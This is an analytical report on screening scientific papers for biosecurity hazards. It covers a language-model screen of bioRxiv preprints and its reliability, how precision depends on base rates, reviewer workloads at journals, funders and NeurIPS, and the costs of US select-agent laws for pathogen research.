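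| Microbiology and bioengineering only | about 6,400 | 12% |
| Keyword filter | 2,361 | 4.5% |
| Filter, then any criterion | about 550 | 1% |
| Filter, then a DURC criterion | about 270 | 0.5% |
| Filter, then all three groups | about 30 | 0.06% |

A "bio" label would have flagged about 96 times as many preprints as the two-stage screen. The bottom three rows are extrapolations. The 1,000 preprints were the latest ones, not a random sample, so a burst of research on one pathogen late in 2025 could have raised the rate, or a quiet period could have lowered it.

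### What a flag meant in the study

A preprint could score 3 without reporting anything dangerous. The instructions defined a 3 as clear contextual evidence or partial direct evidence, and the choice of laboratory animal alone could count as contextual evidence. The use of ferrets, for instance, suggests a study of airborne spread.

One PEPP criterion asks only whether the research involves a pathogen that could plausibly spread widely and uncontrollably among people. A vaccine study could meet that criterion just because of the virus it studied. Sharma and colleagues also gave the model a worked example, a preprint comparing how well H5N1 bird flu viruses from a person, a cow and a mountain lion spread between hamsters. The sample answer scores it 5 for the pathogen, 4 for transmission and 3 for enhancement, on the grounds that differences in transmission imply a potential to adapt. The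 example therefore has the model treat a comparison of existing strains as moderate evidence of enhancement, even though comparing strains is quite different from making a new one.

Another flagged study examined how a bat coronavirus related to SARS-CoV-2 enters cells and evades the immune system, which helps researchers judge whether a virus might jump to people. The study received average scores above 3 for host range, tissue range and pandemic potential. Sharma and colleagues describe its purpose as legitimate and state that they do not argue that flagged preprints are dangerous.

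The study measures how many preprints were flagged, but not precision, the share of flagged preprints that were hazardous. Measuring precision would require experts to read the flagged preprints and judge each one, and the study had no large-scale human check. Titles and abstracts also leave out the methods, supplementary files and code, where the most usable details tend to be. Reading the full papers might clear many of the 232 flagged preprints, but it might also reveal hazards in others whose abstracts seemed harmless.

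### How reliable were the scores?

In several checks by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4.1 evidently did not assign high scores at random. The 1,000 screened preprints averaged 1.16 across all 17 criteria, compared with 0.02 for 500 random preprints that the keyword filter had rejected and 0.001 for another 500 from arXiv, most of them not about biology.

Those low averages don't rule out many missed papers. An average of 0.02 over 500 preprints and 17 criteria adds up to 170 points. Those points could be scattered 1s and 2s with no paper near the threshold, or they could include a single score of 3 on each of several dozen papers. The filter rejected 50,352 preprints, so if 1% of them deserved a flag, that would add about 500 to the 550.

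Agreement between repeated runs was mixed. The study used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that equals 1 when ratings agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. By the usual standard, ratings are reliable at 0.80 and good enough for tentative conclusions at 0.67. GPT-4.1 did not reach 0.80 on any of the 17 criteria and reached about 0.67 on eight. Its lowest score was 0.33, for routes to making or acquiring a dangerous agent. Several criteria have different names in different tables of the paper, so it is hard to tell which hazards the model judged most consistently. Alpha only measures whether the model's ratings are consistent across runs, so a model that made the same mistake three times would score 1.

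A bigger doubt is that the estimate of 550 depends heavily on which language model scored the screened preprints. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave them an average score of 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's average, and would presumably have flagged far fewer at the same threshold. Nobody has shown that GPT-4.1's scores are more accurate.

The study also provides little information about machine learning papers. Most bioRxiv preprints describe laboratory work, and bioinformatics and computational biology make up only about 7% of biology preprints, which would be 3,600 to 4,000 of the 52,713. The keyword list contains agents and their synonyms but no machine learning methods, so a preprint introducing a powerful new protein-design model would probably have been missed unless its abstract named a listed agent. Sharma and colleagues similarly note that new protein designs and synthetic sequences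 from AI models can fall outside rules built around known pathogens.

### From a flag rate to precision

Precision depends on recall, r, and on two other quantities. The *base rate*, b, is the share of all papers in the pool that are hazardous. The *false-positive rate*, f, is the share of harmless papers that the trigger flags. Then:

precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of the pool that is both hazardous and flagged. The denominator adds the harmless papers that are flagged, giving the total share flagged. When hazardous papers are rare, b is tiny and 1 − b is close to 1, so even with a modest false-positive rate, harmless papers far outnumber hazardous ones among those flagged.

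In an invented pool of 10,000 papers, 10 are hazardous, a base rate of 0.1%. A broad trigger flags 3,000 papers, including all 10 hazardous ones, so its recall is 100%. But it also flags 2,990 of the 9,990 harmless papers, a false-positive rate of about 30%, and its precision is 10 ÷ 3,000, or about 0.3%. A narrow trigger flags 100 papers, including seven of the hazardous ones, so its recall is 70%. Its false-positive rate is 93 ÷ 9,990, or about 0.9%, and its precision is 7%.

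The broad trigger flags 2,900 more papers and catches three more hazardous ones, which is nearly 1,000 extra flags for each additional hazardous paper. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm those three papers could do and how many hours reviewers would spend on the rest.

The figure of 3,000 flagged papers out of 10,000 is probably a little high for a machine learning conference. The shares used earlier suggest that "bio" and "cyber" together would flag 11% to 24% of submissions. If the trigger still caught all 10 hazardous papers, its precision would rise to between 0.4% and 0.9%, but more than 99 of every 100 flagged papers would still be harmless.

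On a biology server, the label does worse because it flags every paper. Recall and the false-positive rate are both 100%, and precision equals the base rate, so the label gives reviewers no new information. Even if, very pessimistically, all of the roughly 550 bioRxiv preprints in the estimate above were hazardous, and the screen had missed no others, the precision of a "bio" label would be only about 1%.

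Dividing a trigger's recall by its false-positive rate gives the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that a paper is hazardous. In the invented pool, those odds start at 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. The broad trigger's factor is 100% ÷ 30%, or about 3.3, so a flag raises the odds to about 1 to 300. The narrow trigger's factor is about 75, so a flag raises them to about 1 to 13. These factors don't depend on how common hazardous papers are, as long as each trigger's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. Triggers can therefore be compared without knowing the base rate.

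Precision changes a lot with the base rate. The next table keeps each trigger's recall and false-positive rate fixed.

| Hazardous papers in 10,000 | Precision of broad trigger | Precision of narrow trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 7% |
| 100 | 3% | 43% |
| 500 | 15% | 80% |

If one paper in 100 is hazardous, almost half the papers flagged by the narrow trigger are hazardous, compared with about 3% of those flagged by the broad one. If one in 10,000 is hazardous, even the narrow trigger flags more than 100 harmless papers for each hazardous one. People with different estimates of how common hazardous papers are can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same trigger is any good.

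### Why nobody knows the base rate

The base rate of hazardous papers depends partly on how "hazardous" is defined. If a paper must show AI designing a new human pathogen that someone then made and tested, the rate among published biology papers is probably close to zero, since Chan and colleagues found no such study. If a method only has to be capable of helping with one step of a harmful project, the rate could be several per cent. Red tools also made up about 1% of the tools found for RAND Europe's index, but the match with the bioRxiv figure is probably a coincidence.

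Even with an agreed definition, experts would have to read many papers to estimate how rare hazardous ones are. If they read 1,000 randomly chosen papers and found no hazardous ones, the true rate could still, by a standard statistical rule, be as high as about three in 1,000. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, they would have to read about 3,000 papers and find no hazardous ones. If they read 10,000 papers and found 10 hazardous ones, the true rate could be anywhere from about five to 18 in 10,000. The experts would also need to agree on which papers were hazardous, and they would sometimes have to test a model to find out what it can do.

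The share of flagged papers that are hazardous might also be lower among published papers than among the drafts a reviewer would see before publication, because some researchers presumably drop or edit their most worrying results before posting a preprint. This share can change over time too, because a method that was harmless on its own may become useful to an attacker once better AI agents can carry out the steps around it.

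Precision is easier to measure than the base rate, at least for a narrow trigger. Experts can check what share of a random sample of flagged papers is hazardous, without reading any unflagged ones. A sample of 300 flagged papers should contain about 21 hazardous ones at 7% precision, enough for a rough estimate, but only about one at 0.3%. Recall is harder to measure for both triggers, because experts would have to search for hazardous papers among the thousands that were not flagged.

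## How much work would the flagged papers give reviewers?

If each review took two hours, reviewing all of the roughly 26,000 preprints that bioRxiv receives each year under a "bio" label would take about 29 full-time reviewers. Reviewing the 275 or so that the two-stage screen would flag each year would take a third of one reviewer's time. The two-hour figure is an assumption, because nobody seems to have published a measurement of how long a dual-use review takes. But some journals, funders and conferences have recorded how many papers or projects they reviewed, who reviewed them and what changed.

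### Journals

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) publishes 16 journals, including the *Journal of Virology*, and screens their submissions for dual-use problems. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. Software searches each manuscript for select agents and other worrying words and phrases. ASM also asks its editors questions, such as whether the manuscript focuses on a select agent and whether the experiments made anything more virulent. Flagged manuscripts go to the editor-in-chief and sometimes to a committee that includes current and former members of the NSABB. By February 2023, ASM had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, though it had published some alongside an editorial.

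The only available counts are old. Rappert (2014), in *Why Has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, reports that ASM gave extra biosecurity review to three of 16,000 manuscripts in the years after journal editors agreed on guidelines in 2003. The Nature Publishing Group identified dual-use potential in 28 of its 74,000 biology submissions from 2005 to 2008 and rejected none for that reason. At those rates, about 0.02% and 0.04%, 26,000 preprints would yield five to ten papers a year, which one person could review in a few days.

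That would be a misleading estimate of the workload under a new system. The three ASM manuscripts are only the ones that got extra review. The figure leaves out every keyword match that an editor looked at and dismissed, and journals about microbes probably had a lot of those. Rappert also attributes the low counts partly to how reviewers identify and describe security risks. Many journals may not look for these risks at all. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 life-science journals by David Resnik and colleagues. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7% had a written dual-use policy and 5.8% had reviewed a dual-use study in the previous five years.

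ASM copes with a much higher flag rate when it uses software to check for copied or altered images. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* reports that the software flagged 410 of 2,627 accepted manuscripts in a year, or 16%. In the first month's trial, authors resolved most of the problems by correcting a figure or adding a credit. An editor can compare two images in minutes, but deciding whether a protein-design method would help someone make a toxin takes longer and may not produce a clear answer.

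### Government funders

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. In GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) say that from December 2017 to June 2024 the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents covered by DURC policy. From 2018 to July 2025, NIH referred four projects to its parent department for review. Three went ahead after researchers changed them or removed parts, and the fourth received no funding.

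The four are not a fraction of the 200 to 300, because department-level review applied to a separate category, pathogens enhanced in ways that could cause a pandemic. They also understate how often review had an effect, because a committee at NIH's infectious-disease institute looked at such proposals first, and researchers could remove the worrying part instead of going to the department. The health department doesn't publish how many proposals its agencies turned down because of risk.

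Most of the work happened at lower levels of review. Scientists who were already judging a proposal's merit also noted its biohazards, NIH staff went through a checklist, and committees at the researchers' own institutions did part of the work. The annual total is close to the 275 preprints that the two-stage screen would flag, so existing institutions have managed a load of this size, with the work spread over many committees.

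### Machine learning conferences

NeurIPS has run an ethics review since 2020, and the technical reviewers, who judge a paper's scientific quality, can flag papers for it. The process gives some idea of how much ethics review a conference can handle. Its flag rates are a poor measure of hazards, though, because it covers much besides misuse, including consent, copyright and bias.

| Year | Submissions | Flagged for ethics review | Ethics reviewers |
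|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | 105 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 (4.4%) | 128 |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 (3.8%) | 396 |
| 2025 | 21,575 | not published | 641 |

The 2021 row covers only the main track. The figures for 2022 come from NeurIPS (2023); the chairs' earlier account gave 500 flagged papers.

*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji et al., 2021) describes the most closely documented year. The conference planned to have two ethics reviewers read each flagged paper, with four or five papers per reviewer. Of 264 flagged papers, 48 got only one review and 14 got none, so reviewers wrote at least 452 reviews in total. The conference rejected one paper on ethical grounds and made acceptance conditional on changes for eight others, all of which it eventually accepted. That is about 50 reviews for each of the nine affected decisions. Some authors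 also improved their papers in response to comments that did not affect acceptance.

Many flagged papers turned out to have no apparent ethics problem. Among papers with two ethics reviews in 2021, both reviewers found no issue in about 35% of cases and disagreed in another 26%. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers only because the results were badly presented. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that technical reviewers flagged 115 main-track papers the next year without naming a category of concern. Someone had to check all 115 by hand, and 103 had no apparent problem. In the smaller track for datasets and benchmarks, ethics reviewers confirmed issues in 31 of 81 flagged papers, four of them severe.

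The NeurIPS record also gives a good reason to use a domain label. In 2021 the conference sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but they had only three in common. Two people would agree far more often on whether a paper is about proteins. Using a label would waste a lot of reviewers' time, but authors would be treated more evenly and would know in advance whether to expect a review.

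### Turning papers into hours

The number of full-time reviewers needed is:

reviewers = papers per year × hours per paper ÷ hours one reviewer works per year

Reviewing 26,000 preprints a year at two hours each would take 52,000 hours, or about 29 reviewers working 1,800 hours a year. Reviewing 275 would take 550 hours, or about 0.3 of a reviewer. The table gives results for different assumed times per paper. Its preprint counts are half the two-year totals from the screen by Sharma and colleagues, and its conference row is the sum of the earlier estimates for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2025.

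| Rule | Papers a year | Reviewers at 30 minutes | At 2 hours | At 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bio" label on bioRxiv | 26,000 | 7 | 29 | 116 |
| Keyword filter on bioRxiv | 1,180 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 5 |
| Two-stage screen on bioRxiv | 275 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Science and security papers at three conferences | 4,800–10,800 | 1.3–3 | 5–12 | 21–48 |

Thirty minutes might be enough to confirm that a model of fossil growth is harmless, and most papers under a broad label would be that easy. Two hours is probably too low an estimate for the difficult ones. NeurIPS did not require its ethics reviewers to read whole papers in 2021, but Bengio and colleagues found that reviewers often had to, which was burdensome in the time available. Careful reviews also tend to involve several people. In *The Biorisk Management Casebook*, Greene, Brink and colleagues (2023) found that every profiled organisation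 that did in-depth reviews relied on small-group discussion. A two-hour meeting of five people takes ten person-hours, not counting the time spent reading the paper.

The two-stage row leaves out the time spent on the first stage, which is small even without software. A person spending a minute on each of the 26,000 titles and abstracts would need about 430 hours, or a quarter of a full-time post.

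A government could easily pay 29 salaries, but the return on the extra work looks poor. In the invented pool used earlier, the broad trigger's 2,900 extra flags caught three more hazardous papers. At two hours each, reviewing those flags would take 5,800 hours, or about 1,900 per additional hazardous paper, slightly more than a full-time reviewer works in a year. Catching a paper that could help cause a pandemic is well worth a year's salary, but catching one that could help with only one minor step of a harmful project probably isn't.

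### Finding qualified reviewers

Conferences rely on volunteers, who spend much less than full-time hours on reviewing. In 2024, NeurIPS asked its ethics reviewers to take up to five papers each. At five papers each, reading 26,000 preprints once would take 5,200 volunteers, and reading 275 would take 55.

NeurIPS would not have had enough ethics reviewers in 2025. By the earlier estimates, "bio" and "cyber" labels would have flagged between 2,300 and 5,100 of its submissions that year. With two reviews per paper and five papers per reviewer, it would have needed roughly 900 to 2,050 reviewers. It had 641, enough for about 1,600 papers, and they also had to handle the usual ethics flags.

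The conference also had 21,921 technical reviewers, so it can recruit large numbers of people, but finding people with the right expertise is harder. In 2022, NeurIPS invited 328 people to review for ethics, and 128 accepted. The areas of expertise it listed in 2021 included fairness, legal compliance and "privacy and security", with consent as the example, but not weapons or hacking. A specialist in consent can't be expected to judge whether a new protein model would help someone get past DNA screening.

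Greene and colleagues found this shortage even among organisations that specialise in biology. These organisations depended on small pools of experts, often volunteers, and several sometimes consulted the same person. iGEM, which runs an international student competition in synthetic biology, pays consultants because it has to check hundreds of projects in a short period. Greene and colleagues also report that wider definitions of risk caught more problems but created more review work.

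A machine learning paper about biology needs a reviewer who understands both the model and what a laboratory could do with its output. Few people understand both, so a conference might have to pair a machine learning researcher with a biosecurity specialist, which would double the reviewing hours. Reviewers for security papers are probably easier to find, since many people who publish on machine learning and security already know how attacks work. But someone who can judge whether an agent's exploits would work against real systems will often have better-paid work to do, and may compete with the authors.

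### Delay

An average of 29 reviewers understates the peak workload for conferences, because their papers arrive all at once. The main ethics-review window at NeurIPS in 2024 ran from 15 to 26 July, or ten working days. Reading 2,300 to 5,100 papers in that time, at two hours each, would take about 57 to 128 full-time reviewers. Spread over a year, the same work would take three to six. Five full-time reviewers, each reading 20 papers a week, would take 23 weeks to a year to finish, and the next conference's papers would have arrived by then.

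Preprints come in more steadily, but a queue can still build up. In a simple model with random arrivals and variable review times, the average time from submission to decision is:

average time = 1 ÷ (papers a reviewer can finish per week − papers arriving per week)

A reviewer who can finish 20 papers a week and receives ten will return each one in about half a working day on average. If 19 arrive, the average rises to a full week, and if more than 20 arrive, the backlog keeps growing. A broad trigger is therefore riskier to staff than a narrow one, since a modest error in the estimated number of papers could mean thousands of extra hours. If bioRxiv sent all of its roughly 500 weekly preprints to five such reviewers, the backlog would grow by 400 a week.

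A delay matters more to authors who are used to publishing quickly. ASM advertises an average of 31 days to a first decision and 90 days from submission to publication, so an extra week there would be a nuisance. Machine learning researchers can post a preprint within days of finishing it, and a competing group may post the same idea a few weeks later, so a student whose paper is held for a month could lose the credit for a result. A conference could avoid this by letting authors post preprints before review, but then the review would come too late to keep a dangerous method private.

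Conference reviewing is already under strain. NeurIPS says the growth in submissions makes it challenging to recruit enough people. Koniusz, Chen and colleagues complain in *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025* of late and low-quality reviews, and say that poor communication often delays the search for emergency replacements. In 2023, 76 people volunteered as emergency reviewers for ethics alone. A hazard review would need similar cover from a much smaller group of people.

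### Would reviewers grow careless?

Under the broad trigger in the invented pool, one flagged paper in 300 is hazardous, so a volunteer who reads five flagged papers a year would see a hazardous one about once every 60 years. Under the narrow trigger, which has 7% precision, the same volunteer would see one about every three years. A full-time reviewer under the broad trigger would read 900 papers a year and see three hazardous ones. Greene and colleagues found that organisations had little experience to draw on when they assessed rare risks such as DURC, and that some restricted access to their own past reviews for privacy reasons.

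People also tend to miss things they rarely find. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published in *Nature* in 2005, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

If those rates carried over to papers, the broad trigger's reviewers would receive all ten hazardous papers in the invented pool but miss at least three, so they would catch about seven. The narrow trigger's reviewers would receive seven and miss about one, so they would catch six. The broad trigger's advantage would shrink from three hazardous papers to one, for the same 5,800 extra hours.

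These findings may well not carry over to reviewing papers. Searching an image takes seconds, and some of the misses are hasty answers. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff repeated this kind of experiment in 2007 and let volunteers correct their last response, rare targets were no longer missed more often than common ones. A reviewer with two hours and a list of questions has plenty of time to reconsider. But a reviewer with a backlog of several hundred harmless papers will be tempted to skim. The journal records can't show whether reviewers miss rare hazards in this way, because a reviewer who never finds a serious hazard may be careless or may never have been sent one.

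Airports deal with rare targets by inserting fictional weapons into some of the X-ray images their screeners see. A conference could similarly mix invented hazardous papers in with the real submissions, since reviewers would recognise famous real examples. Adding one for every 20 real papers would increase the workload by 5% and give the organisers a rough measure of how many hazards their reviewers miss. However, the people best able to write convincing fakes are the scarce experts the conference needs as reviewers.

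## What did select-agent listing do to pathogen research?

Listing made research on dangerous pathogens slower and more expensive, and drove some scientists and institutions away. The field still grew. Scientists published more papers on anthrax and Ebola after Congress tightened the rules in 2001 and 2002, but federal biodefence funding rose steeply in the same years, which makes it hard to say how much of the extra expense came from the rules.

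### What the laws of 2001 and 2002 added

The first rules, from 1997, required a laboratory to register if it sent or received a listed agent, but not if it only kept an old sample. In *Pathogen Security*, Morse (2015) recounts how the FBI discovered this gap after the anthrax letters of 2001, when it asked for a list of laboratories holding the bacterium and got one that was probably incomplete. Morse worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and had co-chaired the committee behind the original scheme.

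The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose such as research, with a penalty of up to 10 years in prison. It also barred certain people from the listed agents, including fugitives, users of illegal drugs and anyone convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison. A second law, in June 2002, extended registration to laboratories that merely possess or use an agent. That law also introduced inspections, security standards, FBI checks on staff and a list of animal and plant pathogens.

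In practice this means a lot of record-keeping. *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs* (Jonsson, Cole and colleagues, 2013) describes an inventory that gives the identity, source, date of receipt, number of vials and volume of every stock, and records each vial added or removed. An official at the institution checks the list against the freezers every quarter and must tell the CDC within 24 hours if something goes missing.

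### The anthrax and Ebola study

The main attempt to measure the effects is a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. They compared research on two listed pathogens, the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus, before and after 2002. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that has never been on the list. They left out papers that the rules would not affect, such as review articles.

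Dias and colleagues counted papers, authors and newcomers, used shared authorship to map which institutions worked together, and interviewed researchers by phone. They also divided the number of papers by the research funding recorded in two databases. Morse reports the results of that comparison, and the final column is derived from them.

| Organism | Listed? | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
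|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

The funding spent per anthrax paper rose from about $59,000 to about $333,000, a factor of about 5.7. The cost of a paper on *Klebsiella*, the control, also rose, by a factor of about 1.5, which short accounts of the study tend to leave out. If *Klebsiella* shows what would have happened to the other two without the laws, the laws multiplied the cost of an anthrax paper by about 3.7 (5.7 ÷ 1.5) and the cost of an Ebola paper by about 1.5.

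The other results were mostly better than critics of the laws had feared. The number of papers a year rose markedly, and new scientists entered the field. Many of them soon left, and turnover among authors rose for the listed pathogens but not for *Klebsiella*. Morse suggests that some of those who left were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) quotes Casman's conclusion that there was no mass exodus. More organisations took part than before, the work did not concentrate in a few "gatekeeper" institutions, and the US Army collaborated much more.

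### Did the laws cause the rise in cost?

The *Klebsiella* control rules out explanations that apply to microbiology in general. For example, universities were asking scientists to charge more of their salaries to grants, which would raise the cost of a paper on any bacterium. But the control doesn't account for other changes in biodefence after 2001.

The biggest change was in funding. If anthrax papers per dollar fell to about a sixth of their earlier level while the number of papers rose, annual funding must have grown more than 5.7-fold. If the number of papers doubled, funding grew more than 11-fold. Few fields could absorb that much money in a few years without becoming somewhat less efficient, regardless of the rules.

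Part of the fall could be due to timing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a field receives $1 million a year and that each $1 million produces 17 papers three years later. Its funding then jumps to $5 million a year. For the next three years it still publishes 17 papers a year, so its papers per $1 million drop to 3.4. After that, the extra papers appear and the figure returns to 17. Comparing papers with the same year's funding would therefore show a large temporary fall even if researchers were as productive as before.

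Some of the new money also paid for things that don't produce papers quickly. Jonsson and colleagues report that the government awarded grants to build 13 regional and two national high-containment laboratories. By the 2008 budget, it had spent, allocated or requested about $1.9 billion to build or improve such laboratories. Morse adds that Dias and colleagues did not allow for changes in the kind of research, such as more animal experiments at the two highest of the four biosafety levels. In *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*, Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues (2012) write that tests of new drugs and vaccines for regulatory approval need extra staff and documentation and often take laboratory space from basic research. A successful test may lead to a licensed vaccine but only one or two papers.

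More funding can lower output per scientist even without new buildings or new rules. Lerchenmueller (2018), in *Does more money lead to more innovation?*, studied the doubling of the NIH budget around the turn of the century. Scientists who won their first major grant towards the end of the doubling published 14% fewer papers over the next five years than expected from the earlier pattern, although their grants were larger. Top scientists in particular seem to have chosen safer projects. This effect may explain some of the fall for *Klebsiella*, but it is far smaller than the effect for anthrax.

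Researchers' accounts suggest roughly how much of the increase in cost per paper the rules could explain. One scientist estimated that administration took up 20–25% of his time. Losing a quarter of working time raises the cost per paper by about a third. Others told Casman that the paperwork made their projects take twice as long, which would at most double the cost. These estimates come from only a few people and leave out spending on guards and cameras. Still, a factor of 1.3 to 2 could account for all of the remaining increase for Ebola, but only part of the 3.7-fold increase for anthrax.

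It is also odd that the same laws would affect research on the two pathogens so differently. The laws may have changed Ebola research less because it already took place in the most secure laboratories, or anthrax research may have received a larger share of the new money after the anthrax letters. The published figures don't show whether either explanation is right. The laws very probably raised the cost of research, but the "two- to fivefold" increase that Dias and colleagues reported is better read as the combined effect of the laws and the spending boom.

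### Where the time and money went

Staff checks caused some of the longest delays. Grant interviewed Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious-disease institute, for *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. In 1998 Hensley waited about a month for clearance to enter the top-containment laboratory. After the reforms, new staff waited six to nine months to enter even a lower-level laboratory for training. Shurtleff and colleagues put background investigations at three to 24 months, depending on the institution and the type of clearance.

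Some of that delay has causes other than the select-agent rules. The Army adds requirements, and the basic FBI check usually takes one to a few months for a US citizen. Working with Ebola is slow in any case, because researchers wear pressurised suits and need many hours of supervised practice before they may work alone.

*Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, by Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of the burdens, based on interviews with people at universities, companies and public laboratories. Assessing one person for access to the most dangerous agents could cost over $2,000. A graduate degree involving select agents took one to two years longer than average. Many institutions let fewer people work with the agents, and several cut back or ended their visiting-scientist programmes. Berger and colleagues interviewed a limited number of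 people and present their findings as illustrations of what can happen, so the figures don't measure how common these effects are.

Unclear rules were also expensive. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that its laboratories had sent out anthrax samples that were supposed to be dead but might not have been. From 2017, laboratories therefore had to prove that their methods for killing an agent worked. The regulations set no specific standard, and the guidance was only that the remaining risk should be "as low as realistically possible". University committees couldn't tell what inspectors would accept, so some set extremely strict standards or put off approving anything. Nearly a year later, several virus laboratories still had no approved method. The necessary experiments cost from about $100,000 to several million dollars, which came out of research budgets.

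According to Berger and colleagues, the risk of fines for paperwork mistakes led some scientists to give up select-agent research or move certain experiments to unlisted organisms. Morse describes a survey by Victoria Sutton in which many scientists worried that accidentally breaking a rule would damage their careers. Social Science Space reports Sutton's view that these worries distracted researchers from the safety of the pathogens themselves.

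### Lost collections and collaborations

Microbiologists keep old strains for decades because a sample that seems useless now may help trace an outbreak later. Arturo Casadevall and David Relman have suggested that many curators destroyed their collections when the select-agent rules were introduced, to avoid registering. Morse replies that officials worked hard to place unwanted collections elsewhere, and that some might have been lost anyway for lack of funding. Nobody has counted how many were lost or why.

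One prosecution shows why a curator might have been nervous. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes how Foral, a University of Connecticut graduate student, was told to clear out a freezer and kept some anthrax-infected tissue for his reference collection. Federal prosecutors charged him with unjustified possession of a select agent. His supervisors tried to explain to investigators that keeping specimens was ordinary practice. The frozen tissue posed no direct threat to health, although someone could have grown anthrax from it.

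Moving samples between countries also became harder. When Grant interviewed Hensley, her laboratory had been trying for nine months to get a sample from Germany of the virus that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan. Hensley said other countries had adopted similar laws, which made foreign partners hesitant to share viruses. In surveys of select-agent researchers in 2004 and 2005, over 20% reported that the rules were affecting their collaborations at home and abroad, and about 40% had used research money for the required security upgrades.

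The publication record is less clear. Dias and colleagues found that joint papers by US and foreign authors increased for Ebola but decreased for part of the anthrax literature. The decrease was in research that did not require possessing live, virulent bacteria, where the rules should have mattered least. Foreign scientists may have decided that anything involving anthrax and the United States was too much trouble. If so, the law also discouraged research it did not regulate. But the new funding may also have given American scientists less reason to look for partners abroad.

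Publication counts can't settle how select-agent listing affected pathogen research, because they miss projects that never began. *The Securitization of Science* (2026), which uses joint authorship to study research-security policies, notes that its data similarly miss partnerships abandoned before the first paper. It found that changes across fields contradicted the prediction that security rules deter collaboration, but it could not attribute any change to a particular policy.

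### Who gave up select-agent work

The clearest reports of researchers leaving a field involve SARS, the coronavirus that caused an international outbreak in 2003 and that officials added to the list in 2012. Berger and colleagues report that many researchers then shut down their SARS programmes and moved to unlisted pathogens. One researcher, who left mainly to avoid the administrative work, knew what the rules involved because she had worked with another select agent. However, there had been no known human cases since 2004, so interest and funding may already have been fading.

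Institutions also gave up their registrations, 27 in 2015 and another 16 in 2016. The official reasons were that they had changed their research focus, moved the work to another institution, or wanted less administration. The number of registered institutions fell from 291 at the end of 2015 to 230 in 2024, a drop of about a fifth. Some of those institutions probably lost little by leaving, for example if they kept a few vials that nobody was using.

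Hiring provides a better comparison. Several universities told Berger and colleagues that they had recently hired few or no select-agent researchers but were still hiring people to study unlisted organisms that need similar containment, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. A general decline in dangerous laboratory work would have reduced hiring in both groups. The pattern therefore fits the complaint that listing itself was the problem, although demand for specialists in the listed agents may have weakened for other reasons.

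Some of the institutions that withdrew were ones the government presumably wanted to keep. Veterinary diagnostic laboratories, which test sick animals and may be the first to notice an outbreak, often work in old buildings with open, shared rooms. They couldn't easily limit access to a few people, so they would have had to enrol nearly all their staff in the security programme. Several gave up their registration, and some unregistered laboratories stopped testing for select agents because finding one would bring paperwork and possible penalties. The security rule therefore made the diseases it covered a little harder to detect.

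### Evidence that the rules were workable

Most scientists who complained about the rules did not want to abolish them. In Sutton's survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that these agents should be regulated, and they rated the FBI checks as the most effective part. Hensley described the regulations as a burden that comes with the work. Jonsson and colleagues explain how their own laboratories meet each requirement with layered locks, tracking software and training. But those laboratories were purpose-built with federal grants, so their success is weak evidence that a 40-year-old diagnostic laboratory could do the same.

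*Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* (Galasso, Luo and Zhu, 2023) offers a cleaner test of whether strict rules reduce output. After a research assistant died from burns suffered in a University of California laboratory fire in December 2008, the university introduced more inspections, training and safety protocols. The study tracked 592 chemistry laboratories from 2004 to 2017, comparing "wet" ones, which handle chemicals, with "dry" ones, which do only theory and computation. The two groups had similar trends before the accident. Afterwards, the wet laboratories published about 3% fewer papers a year relative to the dry ones, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

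The laboratories that had used the most dangerous chemicals cut their use of flammable materials and of hazardous compounds they had not worked with before, a change not visible in the averages. Their overall research topics did not seem to change. Stricter rules can therefore affect which materials the most affected researchers use without reducing the number of papers. The California measures show that regulation doesn't automatically cause a large fall in productivity, but the select-agent rules could still have done harm, because they were much stricter and included FBI checks.

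The security benefits are as hard to measure as the costs. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of losses or accidental releases, and none of theft. The only confirmed loss was a fungus that disappeared in transit, one of 3,412 shipments. Morse doesn't give comparable figures from before the laws. Many listed agents also occur in nature, where a person with some training could collect them.

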